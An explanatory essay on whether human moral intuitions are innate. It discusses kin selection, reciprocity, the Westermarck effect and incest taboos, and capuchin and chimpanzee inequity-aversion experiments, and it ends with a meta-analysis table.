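# Are human moral intuitions inborn, and are ethical systems built to justify them?

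## What the question asks, and what evolution could explain

A moral intuition is a quick judgement that something is right or wrong, which a person reaches without conscious reasoning. Someone who buys a concert ticket from a stranger and finds at the door that it is fake gets angry and judges at once that the seller did wrong and ought to be punished. The buyer gives reasons later, if somebody asks for them, such as that the seller lied or that nobody could trade if people behaved like that. Philosophers have argued for about three centuries over how much of such a response is inborn, and over what the reasons contribute when the judgement came first. The question about reasons also applies to ethical theories, because a theory of ethics is a set of reasons written by someone who had moral feelings long before writing it.

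In 1725 Francis Hutcheson attributed moral responses to a "Moral Sense" that God had given people, a passage Jesse Prinz quotes at the start of his case against the idea in *Is Morality Innate?*. Some fifteen years later, David Hume argued, without appealing to God, that people tell virtue from vice by feeling rather than by reason. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), traced much of human behaviour to instincts that other animals share, while Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, thought that learning could account for a good deal of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Psychologists of the later twentieth century tended to emphasise reason. Lawrence Kohlberg of Harvard held that moral verdicts come from conscious reasoning and that people mature morally by learning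 to reason better, a view that had lost ground by the time Prospect published *The emerging moral psychology* (2008). In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized", a line quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged Kohlberg's view, arguing that intuition usually produces the judgement and reasoning defends it afterwards. Haidt (2008) describes the history of the field as a contest between research on moral reasoning and Wilson's "new synthesis" of evolved emotions and intuitions. Researchers have since become less enthusiastic about strong claims of inborn morality and more interested in "moral learning", according to *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*.

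### What "inborn" could mean

The statement that anger at a cheat is inborn could be a claim about capacity, content or difference. The capacity claim is that humans share an inborn ability to judge acts right or wrong, as they share an ability to walk. The content claim is that some particular judgements are inborn too, and "cheats deserve punishment" is a good candidate. The difference claim is that one cheated buyer fumes for a month and another shrugs because their genes differ.

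The capacity for moral judgement and the content of moral judgements could have different origins. On the usual view, children have an inborn capacity for language but still learn Dutch from Dutch speakers. People could likewise have an inborn capacity for moral judgement and learn every particular judgement from their society. The reverse is also possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolution points out. The ability to judge may be a side effect of general intelligence, while evolved emotions have influenced what people judge ever since they began judging. Nobody seriously doubts that evolution has something to do with the capacity, since every complex ability of an evolved animal has an evolutionary history. The dispute is over whether natural selection favoured moral judgement itself, and how much it shaped the content of people's judgements.

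### Innate, universal, heritable

An innate trait is organised before experience, though experience may later revise it. Philosophers have proposed sharper definitions but have not agreed on one. Some count a trait as innate if the genes specify it, others if it develops in much the same way whatever the environment, and a few would drop the word from science. Prinz's definition is useful for morality because it is demanding. It counts a psychological trait as innate when people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait, and not through mechanisms that evolved for something else.

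Innate traits can vary with circumstances and learning. In the blue-headed wrasse, a fish, the largest female turns into a male when the male that leads the harem dies; both forms are inborn, and circumstances select between them. A starling has an inborn ability to learn songs but picks up the songs themselves from other birds, many of them of other species. Prinz uses both animals to show how flexible inborn traits can be. An inborn moral sense of either sort would leave room for societies with quite different rules. The speed of an intuition doesn't show that it is inborn, since learned skills can also produce quick judgments. A chess master, for example, often sees the right move before being able to say why.

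A moral rule could be universal without being inborn. Most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing, religion and marriage, and Prinz thinks it unlikely that any of these is innate. People everywhere face the same problems with the same sort of brain, so they find the same solutions. Prinz also doubts that a rule against harm, the most obvious candidate for a moral universal, is found everywhere. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had beheaded an innocent person from the next village. Prinz argues that a rule against harm with exceptions this large amounts to advice not to hurt people when there is nothing to gain by it.

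Heritability causes the most confusion. It is the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* defines the broad version as the genetic variance in a trait divided by the total variance. Researchers estimate it in humans largely by comparing identical twins with fraternal ones. Having two legs is as innate as any human trait, yet its heritability is near zero, because most people with fewer than two lost a leg to accident, illness or a problem in the womb. Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, makes the same point about fingers and toes, since thalidomide taken during pregnancy caused many babies to be born with fewer than the usual number. Block also gives an example of a trait that is highly heritable but not innate. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was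 highly heritable because the difference between wearers and non-wearers went with a chromosomal difference, even though no genes code for wearing jewellery.

Heritability also depends on the environment. If a community gives all its children equal schooling, the heritability of their IQ goes *up*, because schooling now accounts for less of the difference between them. It would be absurd to conclude that their intelligence had become more innate, a point made in an earlier version of the Stanford entry on innateness. So a high heritability for, say, harshness towards cheats would support the difference claim but leave open whether anger at cheats is inborn.

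### Relatives, favours and the choice of partners

Natural selection spreads traits that leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, which makes it odd, at first sight, that any animal should bear a cost for the sake of another. W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection (1964) removed much of the oddity. A gene can spread by helping its bearer to reproduce, and it can also spread by causing its bearer to help relatives who carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which the help pays:

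*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is how many fewer offspring the helper has because of helping, *b* is how many more the relative has, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. The value of *r* is one half for full siblings and for parent and child, and about zero for strangers.

Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, work through the case of siblings. Suppose a woman has food that would let her raise one more child or let her sister raise three more. Each of her sister's children counts for half as much as her own, so the gift is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, more than the one child she gives up. A gene that disposes people to give in such a case will therefore spread. Now suppose the food would let the sister raise only 1.5 more children on average. The family would still gain from the gift, but ½ ×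 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than one, so a gene for giving on those terms will become rarer.

Nobody does this calculation before feeding a sister. Cosmides and colleagues insist that the reason a feeling evolved differs from what the person who has it wants. A mother loves her child without planning to spread her genes, and she descends from mothers whose love kept their children alive. Selection could therefore leave behind affection, a sense that family comes first, and perhaps some guilt at having let a brother go hungry. Most people believe that they owe more to relatives than to strangers. But this doesn't explain the case of the ticket seller, who is not a relative.

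Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocity (1971) does better there. Reciprocity means helping others who are likely to help in return. Suppose a hunter with too much meat gives some to a hungry neighbour, losing 1 while the neighbour gains 3, and the neighbour does the same for him the following week. Each ends up 2 ahead. But a neighbour who takes the meat and gives nothing back gains 3 while the giver loses 1, so a habit of helping everybody would soon die out wherever such neighbours were common. Resentment protects the giver by making him stop giving, and it may frighten the cheat into returning the favour. Guilt protects the cheat from his own short-sightedness, because a man who feels bad enough to make amends may keep his partner, and ten more exchanges at 2 each are worth far more than a single theft at 3.

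Two people can keep cooperating without punishment as long as each is free to switch partners, according to models that Cosmides and colleagues cite, but cooperation in a larger group breaks down unless its members punish those who take and never contribute. Where people can choose their partners, a reputation for fairness is valuable, and perhaps the most dependable way to get one is to care about being fair. The philosopher Philip Kitcher includes reputation in a longer history, in which guilt and resentment evolved together with the ability to follow norms, among ancestors who lived in coalitions, and those with a strong sense of obligation became known as good allies.

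This shows that a disposition to resent cheats would have been advantageous, but not that natural selection produced it, since children might also acquire it by growing up among people who resent cheats. Returning favours is also different from judging that one ought to return them. Bees die for their colonies but, as Prinz notes, nobody credits them with a moral sense. For Prinz, a full moral judgement about cheating involves anger at a person who cheats somebody else and a readiness to feel guilty if one cheats.

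### Moral judgement as a by-product

Prinz thinks that selection never favoured moral judgement as such. Pigeons have no inborn gift for the piano, but B. F. Skinner taught them to play toy pianos through their general ability to learn from reward. Performing fleas toss a ball back and forth because their trainer has coated it with a chemical that fleas instinctively fling away. Morality could likewise arise from both general learning and instincts that evolved for other purposes. Prinz's ingredients are ordinary emotions, such as a child's fear of losing a parent's love; emotions about emotions, such as guilt at not feeling sorry; the ability to take another person's point of view, which lets a bystander feel angry for the victim; and a few inborn social habits, such as returning favours. Intelligence makes cheating easy and tempting, so every society needs rules against it and trains its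 children to feel bad about breaking them.

Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, reach a similar position by a different path. They separate three versions of the claim that morality evolved. They find two fairly well supported but of little consequence for philosophy, and the strongest unsupported. *The Containment Problem and the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (Millhouse, Bush and Moss, 2016) summarizes the strongest version as the claim that evolution produced specifically *moral* thinking. On Machery and Mallon's reading, the evidence supports only a general capacity for norms, which would include norms about table manners as well as norms about fraud.

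Much therefore depends on whether people everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students found that American children do so by about age three. The children judged, for example, that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, collect later findings that conflict with Turiel's. Richard Shweder reported in 1985 that Indians treated as moral many matters of food, sex and clothing that Americans treated as convention. Some studies found that children did not grasp the distinction until as late as their late teens. When Kelly and colleagues asked people in 2007 about whipping, the abuse of prisoners and even slavery, their answers tended to depend on whether an authority permitted the practice. These findings undermine the idea of a distinct moral faculty that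 develops on a set schedule, though they leave room for narrower inborn reactions.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, however, infer from an experiment that people evolved a specialised ability to reason about social rules. They gave people a puzzle that involved looking for violations of a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that people made fewer mistakes when the rule forbade drinking below a certain age than when it linked numbers with colours. But adults have a lifetime's practice with rules about who may do what, and almost none with rules about numbers and colours, so a learned skill would explain the result nearly as well.

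The camps disagree less than they seem to. Those whom Heyes (2023) labels "norm psychologists" think that people inherit mental processes specialised for norms. But Cosmides and colleagues reject a single "moral module" and propose a number of separate systems, each for a different kind of relationship. They expect, for instance, that people's sense of a fair share will depend on whether they think a hungry man was unlucky or lazy. In *The rise of moral cognition*, Joshua Greene compares morality to the category of vehicles, which share a purpose but little machinery. The camps still disagree about whether any of the parts evolved specifically for dealing with cheats and partners.

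### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

A rationalisation is a reason someone gives for a judgement that the reason did not produce. A justification is a consideration that supports the judgement, no matter who thinks of it or when. Sometimes the same reason both explains and justifies a belief, as when someone believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 because of a valid proof that there is always one between any whole number greater than 1 and its double. At the other extreme, someone acts on a hypnotist's suggestion and then makes up a motive. Haidt places most everyday moral judgement closer to the hypnosis case.

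A rationalisation can still be a good argument. If a cheated buyer loses his temper and an hour later argues that nobody could trade if sellers behaved like that, he has a decent objection to fraud. But he cannot cite his certainty as a sign that the argument is sound, since he would have been just as certain without it. Philosophers today dismiss the old case against interracial marriage as rationalisation because its arguments failed whenever people examined them and racial prejudice explained why people believed the conclusion anyway. Explaining the belief would not have been enough alone. Evolution has very probably strengthened parents' concern for their children, for example, but parents may also see, correctly, that they have good reason to look after them.

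### Moral agents and moral systems

The word "morality" has an empirical sense and a normative one. In the empirical sense, it is the behavior to be explained: people judge, feel guilt and punish cheats. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, treated it as the enactment of a society's rules, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*. In the normative sense, morality is how people *ought* to live, whether or not anyone lives that way. The term "moral agent" is used here in the empirical sense, for a person who judges and acts morally, described as they are. A moral system is a set of principles that says how people ought to act and offers a justification. According to utilitarianism, for example, the right act is the one that does the most good, with everyone counting equally. Deontology, on which some acts are forbidden or required whatever good would result, is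 also a moral system.

A survey can establish how many people think they should make large sacrifices for distant strangers, but not whether they should. A society's moral code, as an anthropologist might record it, is part of the description of agents, however many principles it contains, and so is a philosopher's biography. Whether Immanuel Kant's argument against lying works is a question about his system, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a Pietist upbringing led him to his views. Some philosophers do argue from the evolutionary origins of moral belief to scepticism about morality in general, but their argument needs the further premise that those origins had nothing to do with truth.

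If people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, human nature limits what an ethical system can reasonably ask. The most radical utilitarians want parents to stop favouring their own children over the children of strangers. Cosmides and colleagues question whether parents could do this, and ask what would happen to the children if they did.

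## Sibling incest: an aversion and the rule against it

Most people find the thought of sex with a brother or sister repellent, and most societies forbid it. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck argued that children who grow up in close contact acquire an innate aversion to sex with each other, now called the Westermarck effect. He thought this aversion became custom and law because nearly everybody feels it towards their own siblings. Even if he was right about the aversion, societies might have adopted the rule for some other reason.

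The aversion would have been useful because inbreeding harms children. Most people carry a few genes that harm a child only if the child inherits a copy from each parent. Suppose a man carries one such gene, as does one in a hundred people in the population. If he has a child with an unrelated woman, the chance that the child gets two copies is 1/100 × 1/4, or 1 in 400. His sister has an even chance of carrying the gene, so the chance with her is 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 in 8. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) point out in *The architecture of human kin detection* that parasites add to the harm, because they do more damage among genetically similar hosts.

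People can't see who shares their genes, so an instinct against inbreeding has to rely on signs of kinship. Hunter-gatherer children stayed near their parents, and therefore near their siblings, so spending years growing up together was a good sign that two children were related. If Westermarck was right, unrelated children who grow up together should also lose sexual interest in each other.

That odd prediction is largely why biologists treat incest as the best example of an instinct behind a norm. If people learned from their culture to avoid relatives, they would have no reason to make this mistake. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in 1978 that "only a bigot" could still think incest avoidance was entirely cultural. Richard Dawkins, who said he usually resisted simple genetic explanations of human social behaviour, made an exception for this one. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck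 Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, quotes both and thinks their confidence is misplaced.

### Brides raised as sisters, and children raised in groups

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf began studying arranged marriage in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s. In a "major" marriage, the couple met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, a family adopted a young girl, raised her as a daughter and later married her to their son. Wolf compared more than 14,000 marriages. The major ones produced 25 per cent more children, and the minor ones ended in divorce two and a half times as often, according to Shor and Simchai's critical review, *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009). The younger the girl was when she arrived, the fewer children she later had and the more likely she was to divorce, especially if she arrived before the age of three. In a Lebanese village, Justine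 McCabe found a similar pattern among men who had married their father's brother's daughter, often a childhood companion. These couples had 23 per cent fewer children than others and four times the divorce rate.

Couples in minor marriages had other reasons to be unhappy. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly and favoured the son, and neighbours looked down on such matches. The couple also grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time they had to consummate the marriage, so they may have been recoiling from a taboo they already knew. Wolf considered and rejected several alternative explanations. Low status can't easily explain why the age of adoption mattered, since neighbours presumably despised all minor marriages alike. But harsh treatment and the taboo might explain it, because a girl adopted at one would have had more years of any bad treatment than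 a girl adopted at five, and probably a firmer belief that the boy was her brother. Minor marriages also produced more than four children on average, which is hard to reconcile with an aversion as strong as disgust.

Israel's kibbutzim, or collective rural communities, provided the other famous test. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in same-age groups, typically of about fifteen. The children ate, slept and washed together and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised this way. The abstract of his 1971 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no marriages between members of the same group, but the figure generally used is 14. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, 12 of those couples had joined the same group only after the age of three, and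 eight of the 12 only after six. Shepher calculated that about 4 per cent of marriages would fall within small groups if people chose spouses without regard to upbringing, whereas the 14 marriages make up about half of one per cent of those he examined.

However, John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and found the rate close to what one would expect once other available partners were counted. Most kibbutz children went into the army after school and met many new people there. Shepher also believed that parents approved of marriages within the group, but the evidence was one parent's joke, and earlier observers had reported strong disapproval of sex between group-mates.

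Marriage is a poor measure of desire, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the system. A third reported strong attraction to at least one group-mate, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Most of the rest were indifferent, and only two, both women, described anything like aversion. Only three had had full consensual sex with a group-mate. When asked why they had held back or felt nothing, half mentioned not wanting to damage the group. A 32-year-old woman said the idea of sex with her brothers clearly put her off, but sex with her group-mates "simply" had not crossed her mind.

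Shor and Simchai's interviewees had on average about six group-mates of the other sex, and feeling attracted to just one of them was enough to count as attraction. The interviews also did not compare these feelings with how strongly the same people felt about outsiders, a weakness Shor later acknowledged. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell objected that many of the younger interviewees had grown up when kibbutz children were already sleeping at home. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, replied that they had interviewed only people who spent at least their first six years in the full communal system. According to Westermarck's theory, the aversion should have developed by that age. In *Misconstruals Miss the Mark*, Kushnick and Fessler (2012) defend Westermarck and accuse other critics of his theory, who call the evidence weak, of using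 the literature selectively.

The disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. Shor and Simchai accept that growing up together probably reduces sexual desire, and Shor concedes that the Taiwanese and Lebanese marriages suggest it does so even when families encourage the match. But they deny that growing up together produces revulsion without a taboo.

### How people detect a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides looked for the effect in ordinary families. In the earlier of two studies, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (2003), they asked 186 Californian students to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were. The list included killing one's wife, smoking dope, and sex or marriage between a brother and sister. All the acts were other people's, so the students did not have to describe their own inclinations.

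Students who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex condemned sibling incest more severely. Among the 112 who had such a sibling, the correlation was a modest 0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in their rankings. Years spent with a sibling of the same sex made no difference, so the link was not just a result of growing up in a stable, traditional family. Once the researchers allowed for years together, genetic relatedness no longer predicted how severely students condemned incest. Among the 13 students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step- or adoptive, the correlation was 0.61, though this is a very small sample.

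The link remained when the researchers also controlled for the parents' general attitude to sex. This weakens a cultural explanation but doesn't rule it out. A boy who lives with his sister for eighteen years has more chances to hear that siblings must not have sex than a boy who lived with his for five, and a parent's general views on sex would be a poor measure of how often he heard it.

The 2007 study by Lieberman and colleagues, with over 600 participants, is harder to explain away. An older child often sees their mother carry and nurse a new baby, which is about as good a sign as there is that the baby is a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling and has to rely on time spent living together. Lieberman and colleagues predicted that people would use whichever cue they had. Among people thinking of an older sibling, years spent living together predicted how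 much they helped that sibling, how disgusted they were by the thought of sex with them, and how wrong they thought sibling incest was in general. Among people who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, help and aversion were high regardless of how long the two had lived together.

If the aversion were simple habituation, a loss of interest in whatever is familiar, it should have grown with the years in both groups. The pattern fits better with a mechanism that estimates kinship and then adjusts both generosity, as kin selection would favour, and sexual interest. Such a mechanism is close to the dedicated one that Prinz's demanding definition of innateness requires. The cues also mattered more than people's conscious beliefs about who was a real sibling. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) likewise found that co-residence influenced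 how 196 people from mixed families got on with their siblings more than genetic relatedness did.

The part about *moral* judgement is the weakest. In the 2007 study it rested on 47 people thinking of an older sibling and 30 thinking of a younger one, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a later, small study, found that years with a same-sex sibling influenced moral judgement and years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of the 2003 result.

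The nursing-mother cue might also explain the kibbutz interviews, because children there never saw their own mother with their group-mates as babies. Shor answers that they seldom saw her with their siblings either, since siblings lived in other children's houses. Yet kibbutz adults find sex with a sibling far more repellent than sex with a group-mate. Shor allows that children may have smelled traces of breastfeeding on their mothers, but thinks the stronger aversion to siblings may come from the incest taboo, which is as strong in the kibbutz as anywhere.

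### From "I do not want this" to "nobody may do this"

Someone who hates liver doesn't usually think it is wrong for other people to eat it. So even a perfectly reliable aversion to sex with one's own siblings would not explain why people condemn incest between others. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, argues that Westermarck's theory cannot explain how the aversion leads to the condemnation.

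Part of the gap concerns whom the aversion and the taboo cover, a mismatch the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1983. The taboo forbids a brother and sister who were separated at birth and meet at 25 to sleep together, but they have no childhood aversion to each other. Two unrelated children who grew up in one house may feel the aversion, though they are not siblings. Neven Sesardic replied that people make sense of their feelings with the nearest familiar category, and "my sister" is far more familiar than "a person I spent my early childhood with". Cofnas objects that "sister" may be familiar only because societies already had rules about sisters. But he also grants that early humans would easily have noticed which children a woman had borne, and they could then readily have noticed that two children had the same mother. Sesardic's answer seems good enough here, since a rule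 that grew out of a feeling need not cover exactly the cases that trigger the feeling.

The harder part, which Wolf called the moralisation problem, is explaining why people who avoid incest themselves would also forbid it to others. If nearly everyone already avoids something, it is not obvious why it needs a rule. One practical answer is that the aversion often fails. According to *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do. That gives people a reason to want a rule, but harm to victims doesn't explain why the taboo also covers consenting adults.

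Westermarck argued that people feel a similar disgust at the thought of others committing incest, and that this disgust readily turns into disapproval. But people find many acts disgusting without condemning them, such as eating pig brains or picking one's nose in private. Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word and then had them read about a student who chose discussion topics for meetings. On average, they rated the student's behaviour 14 out of 100 for wrongness when the story contained the word and 2.7 when it didn't, but even 14 amounts to "not wrong".

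Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tested Westermarck's answer on 49 adults from kibbutzim, and Cofnas examines their results in detail. One survey used scenarios modelled on Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, siblings who have secret and harmless sex. People who had spent longer with their group-mates were no more inclined to condemn sex within a group. In the other survey, people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, and those who had spent more years together ranked sex between group-mates as somewhat more wrong. But its average rank was 8.86, which made it less wrong than speeding, at 6.66, and far less wrong than sex between a brother and sister, at 3.76. These figures suggest that personal aversion may slightly shift a moral ranking but is far from enough to produce a taboo.

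Another proposal is that selection could have favoured opposing incest between one's relatives. If a woman's brother and sister have a sickly child together, they give it resources that might have gone to healthy nieces and nephews of hers. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, surveyed 663 people about their families and found that such fitness costs predicted aversion whether or not the person imagined taking part. Lieberman and colleagues add that in small ancestral bands most of the people one could influence were kin. This would explain quite well why people care about their own family's conduct, but it explains the condemnation of strangers only if the feeling extends beyond the cases it evolved for. That may well happen, but it is an extra assumption.

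Cofnas favours a simpler explanation, that people prohibited incest because they noticed that it harmed the children. Everyone in a small community had a reason to object, since they had to support any child who could not grow up to work or fight. The harm also came to the children of siblings rather than those of unrelated childhood companions. This explanation would account for both mismatches. William Durham found that people in 20 of the 60 cultures he examined said incest produced bad offspring. In the late sixth century, Pope Gregory I defended the ban on marriage between first cousins by saying that experience showed their children could not thrive.

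These statements are weaker evidence than they look, since people also give reasons for rules they hold on other grounds. When an anthropologist asks why incest is forbidden, some of the answers may be rationalisations of a disgust that came first. Gregory's church also had a financial interest in the ban on cousin marriage, because people who could not marry their cousins more often died without heirs and left it their property. Until the 1960s most Western scientists thought inbreeding harmless, yet they did not conclude that siblings might marry, so in modern times the taboo did not depend on a belief that inbreeding does harm. Cofnas replies that a taboo can last after people forget its purpose, which is true but makes the theory hard to test.

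Exceptions to the taboo count against the idea that the instinct leads directly to the rule. Commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred marriage between siblings for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian religious authorities encouraged it for about a millennium and a half. Many other traditional societies had no norm on the subject. The aversion may have been enough to prevent sibling incest in those societies, so they are consistent with its existence, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it generates a prohibition wherever people feel it. In *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, Wolf accordingly explains the taboo separately from the avoidance, while regarding the avoidance as natural.

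The aversion could still have helped the rule last. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020), a doctoral thesis, suggests that evolved desires shape norms mainly through the people who make and enforce them, and that rules which frustrate many people's impulses are less stable. Most people don't want sex with their siblings, so a ban on it would survive easily, whoever thought of it and for whatever reason. On this account, biology affects which rules last but doesn't supply the judgement that incest is wrong.

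If Cofnas is right about the gap, it also weakens kin selection's explanation of why people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A mother's instinct is to favour her own children. If she cares what her neighbours do, that instinct should make her want them to favour her children too, but most people accept a rule that parents should favour their own.

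## Unequal pay for monkeys: whether animals have a sense of fairness

According to Trivers's theory of reciprocity, an animal that trades favours has a reason to mind getting too little in return. One way it could notice is by comparing its own share with another's. Economists and psychologists call a negative response to unequal shares inequity aversion. The aversion is disadvantageous when the one who objects gets less, as when an employee resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job, and advantageous when the one who objects gets more, as when the better-paid colleague feels uneasy about the difference. Nobody teaches monkeys that equal work deserves equal pay, so if monkeys objected to unequal pay, the human objection would probably be partly a product of evolution too.

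### The capuchin experiment

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, then at Emory University, published the first test in 2003. They worked with brown capuchins, South American monkeys that readily share food. Their capuchins had at least two years' practice at bartering. The experimenter gave a monkey a small piece of granite and held out an open hand. If the monkey returned the stone within 60 seconds, she got either a quarter-slice of cucumber or a grape. Every capuchin preferred the grape at least nine times out of ten, but all of them would trade for cucumber when nothing else was on offer.

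Two monkeys of the same sex sat side by side with a mesh partition between them and took turns, 25 exchanges each, with the partner always going first. Five males and five females began the study. The males behaved the same whether the pay was equal or not, and only the five females completed all four conditions:

- **Equality test:** both monkeys exchanged their stones for cucumber.
- **Inequality test:** the partner got a grape for her stone and the subject got cucumber.
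- **Effort control:** the partner got a grape for doing nothing, and the subject still had to trade for cucumber.
- **Food control:** the subject was alone. The experimenter put a grape where the partner normally sat, then traded with the subject for cucumber.

The monkeys completed 95 per cent of their exchanges when pay was equal, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes*. The rate fell to 60 per cent when the partner earned a grape and to 20 per cent when she got one for nothing. In a little under half of the failed exchanges, the monkey didn't hand back the stone. In the rest, she refused the cucumber or didn't eat it, and sometimes threw it out of the chamber.

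The food control complicates these results, because the monkeys refused significantly more often there than in the equality test, although no other monkey was getting anything. Brosnan and de Waal reported significantly more refusals than in the food control only when the partner got grapes for no work. They put more weight on how behaviour changed during a session. Refusals tended to rise over the 25 exchanges when a partner was present and to fall when the monkey was alone, which suggested to them that the monkeys were reacting to the sight of a partner eating grapes.

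This evidence is thin. Refusals also rose slightly when both monkeys got cucumber, so some of the increase may have been boredom. Five animals are also too few to show much, since all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen.

### Unfairness or disappointment

In 2004 the psychologist Clive Wynne objected that the monkeys might have been reacting to the grapes rather than to a partner receiving them, since the equality test was the only one with no grapes in view. In *Fair refusal by capuchin monkeys*, Brosnan and de Waal (2004) maintained that the two situations differed, because refusals increased only when a partner was there to receive the grapes.

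Wynne's alternative became known as the disappointment hypothesis. A monkey that sees a grape may lose interest in cucumber, just as a person may lose interest in an apple once a cake appears, without considering who will get the better food. To separate disappointment from inequity aversion, an experimenter has to show the animal a better food that nobody else receives, for instance by putting it in an empty cage, or by holding it up to both animals and then giving both the worse food. An inequity-averse animal should refuse the worse food more often when a partner gets the grape than when the grape is only shown, whereas a disappointed animal should refuse about equally often in both cases.

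Some early studies had other flaws that could produce refusals. Roma and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a monkey that had earlier been the better-rewarded partner would find cucumber worse than the food it had received before. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2009) noted that the original capuchin study and a 2005 study of chimpanzees had both confounded the conditions with the order in which the animals went through them. In an earlier experiment of their own, which handed out food without an exchange, apes refused fewer pieces when a partner was getting something better. By contrast, Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, reported disadvantageous inequity aversion in male capuchins, although males had shown no effect in 2003.

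A chimpanzee might also be disappointed in the person handing out the food. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, tested this by having either a human or a machine distribute the rewards, with or without a partner in the next room. The subject always got the worse food. If the chimpanzees minded inequality, they should have refused most when a partner was there, regardless of who or what handed out the food. Instead they refused more when a human was responsible than when the machine was, and the partner made no difference. This suggests they were bothered that the human could have treated them better. Scimex's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional* describes a related finding that chimpanzees reacted less badly to the worse food if they could see that the human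 was physically unable to reach the better one. It made no difference when the human appeared not to know where the better food was.

Refusing food is also an odd way to protest against unequal pay. Experiments with people mostly use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) points out that a human refusal in this game reduces inequality, while a monkey that rejects cucumber increases it, because the partner still has the grape. People do sometimes turn money down in the impunity game, a variant in which the other player loses nothing if they refuse, and *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* tentatively likens the capuchins' behaviour to theirs. But *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*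 (McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues, 2015) reports no inequity aversion in capuchins given a costly choice modelled on the tests used with people.

### Pooling sixty thousand trials

By the early 2020s, researchers had reported inequity aversion in crows, macaques, marmosets, mice, dogs and other animals, but others had failed to find it in several of the same species. Most of the studies used only a handful of animals. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) therefore requested the raw data behind 30 publications and obtained it for 23, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations of an animal accepting or refusing. All the studies paired one subject with one partner, and 20 of the 23 used the token exchange.

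Ritov and colleagues labelled every trial by whether a partner was getting a better deal, meaning better food or the same food for less work, and by whether the animal could see a better food than its own being handled or eaten. The two labels sometimes differ, because a grape in an empty cage counts as a better food on show but not as a better deal for a partner. They then used three statistical models to compare different sets of trials, allowing for differences between species, studies and individual animals.

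The table converts the estimates of Ritov and colleagues to odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. If an animal normally refuses 10 per cent of offers, an odds ratio of 2 means it would refuse about 18 per cent.

| Effect on the odds of refusal | All species | Capuchins | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: partner gets a better deal, against all other trials | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) |
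| Model 2: better food on show, against none on show | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) |
| Model 3: partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) |

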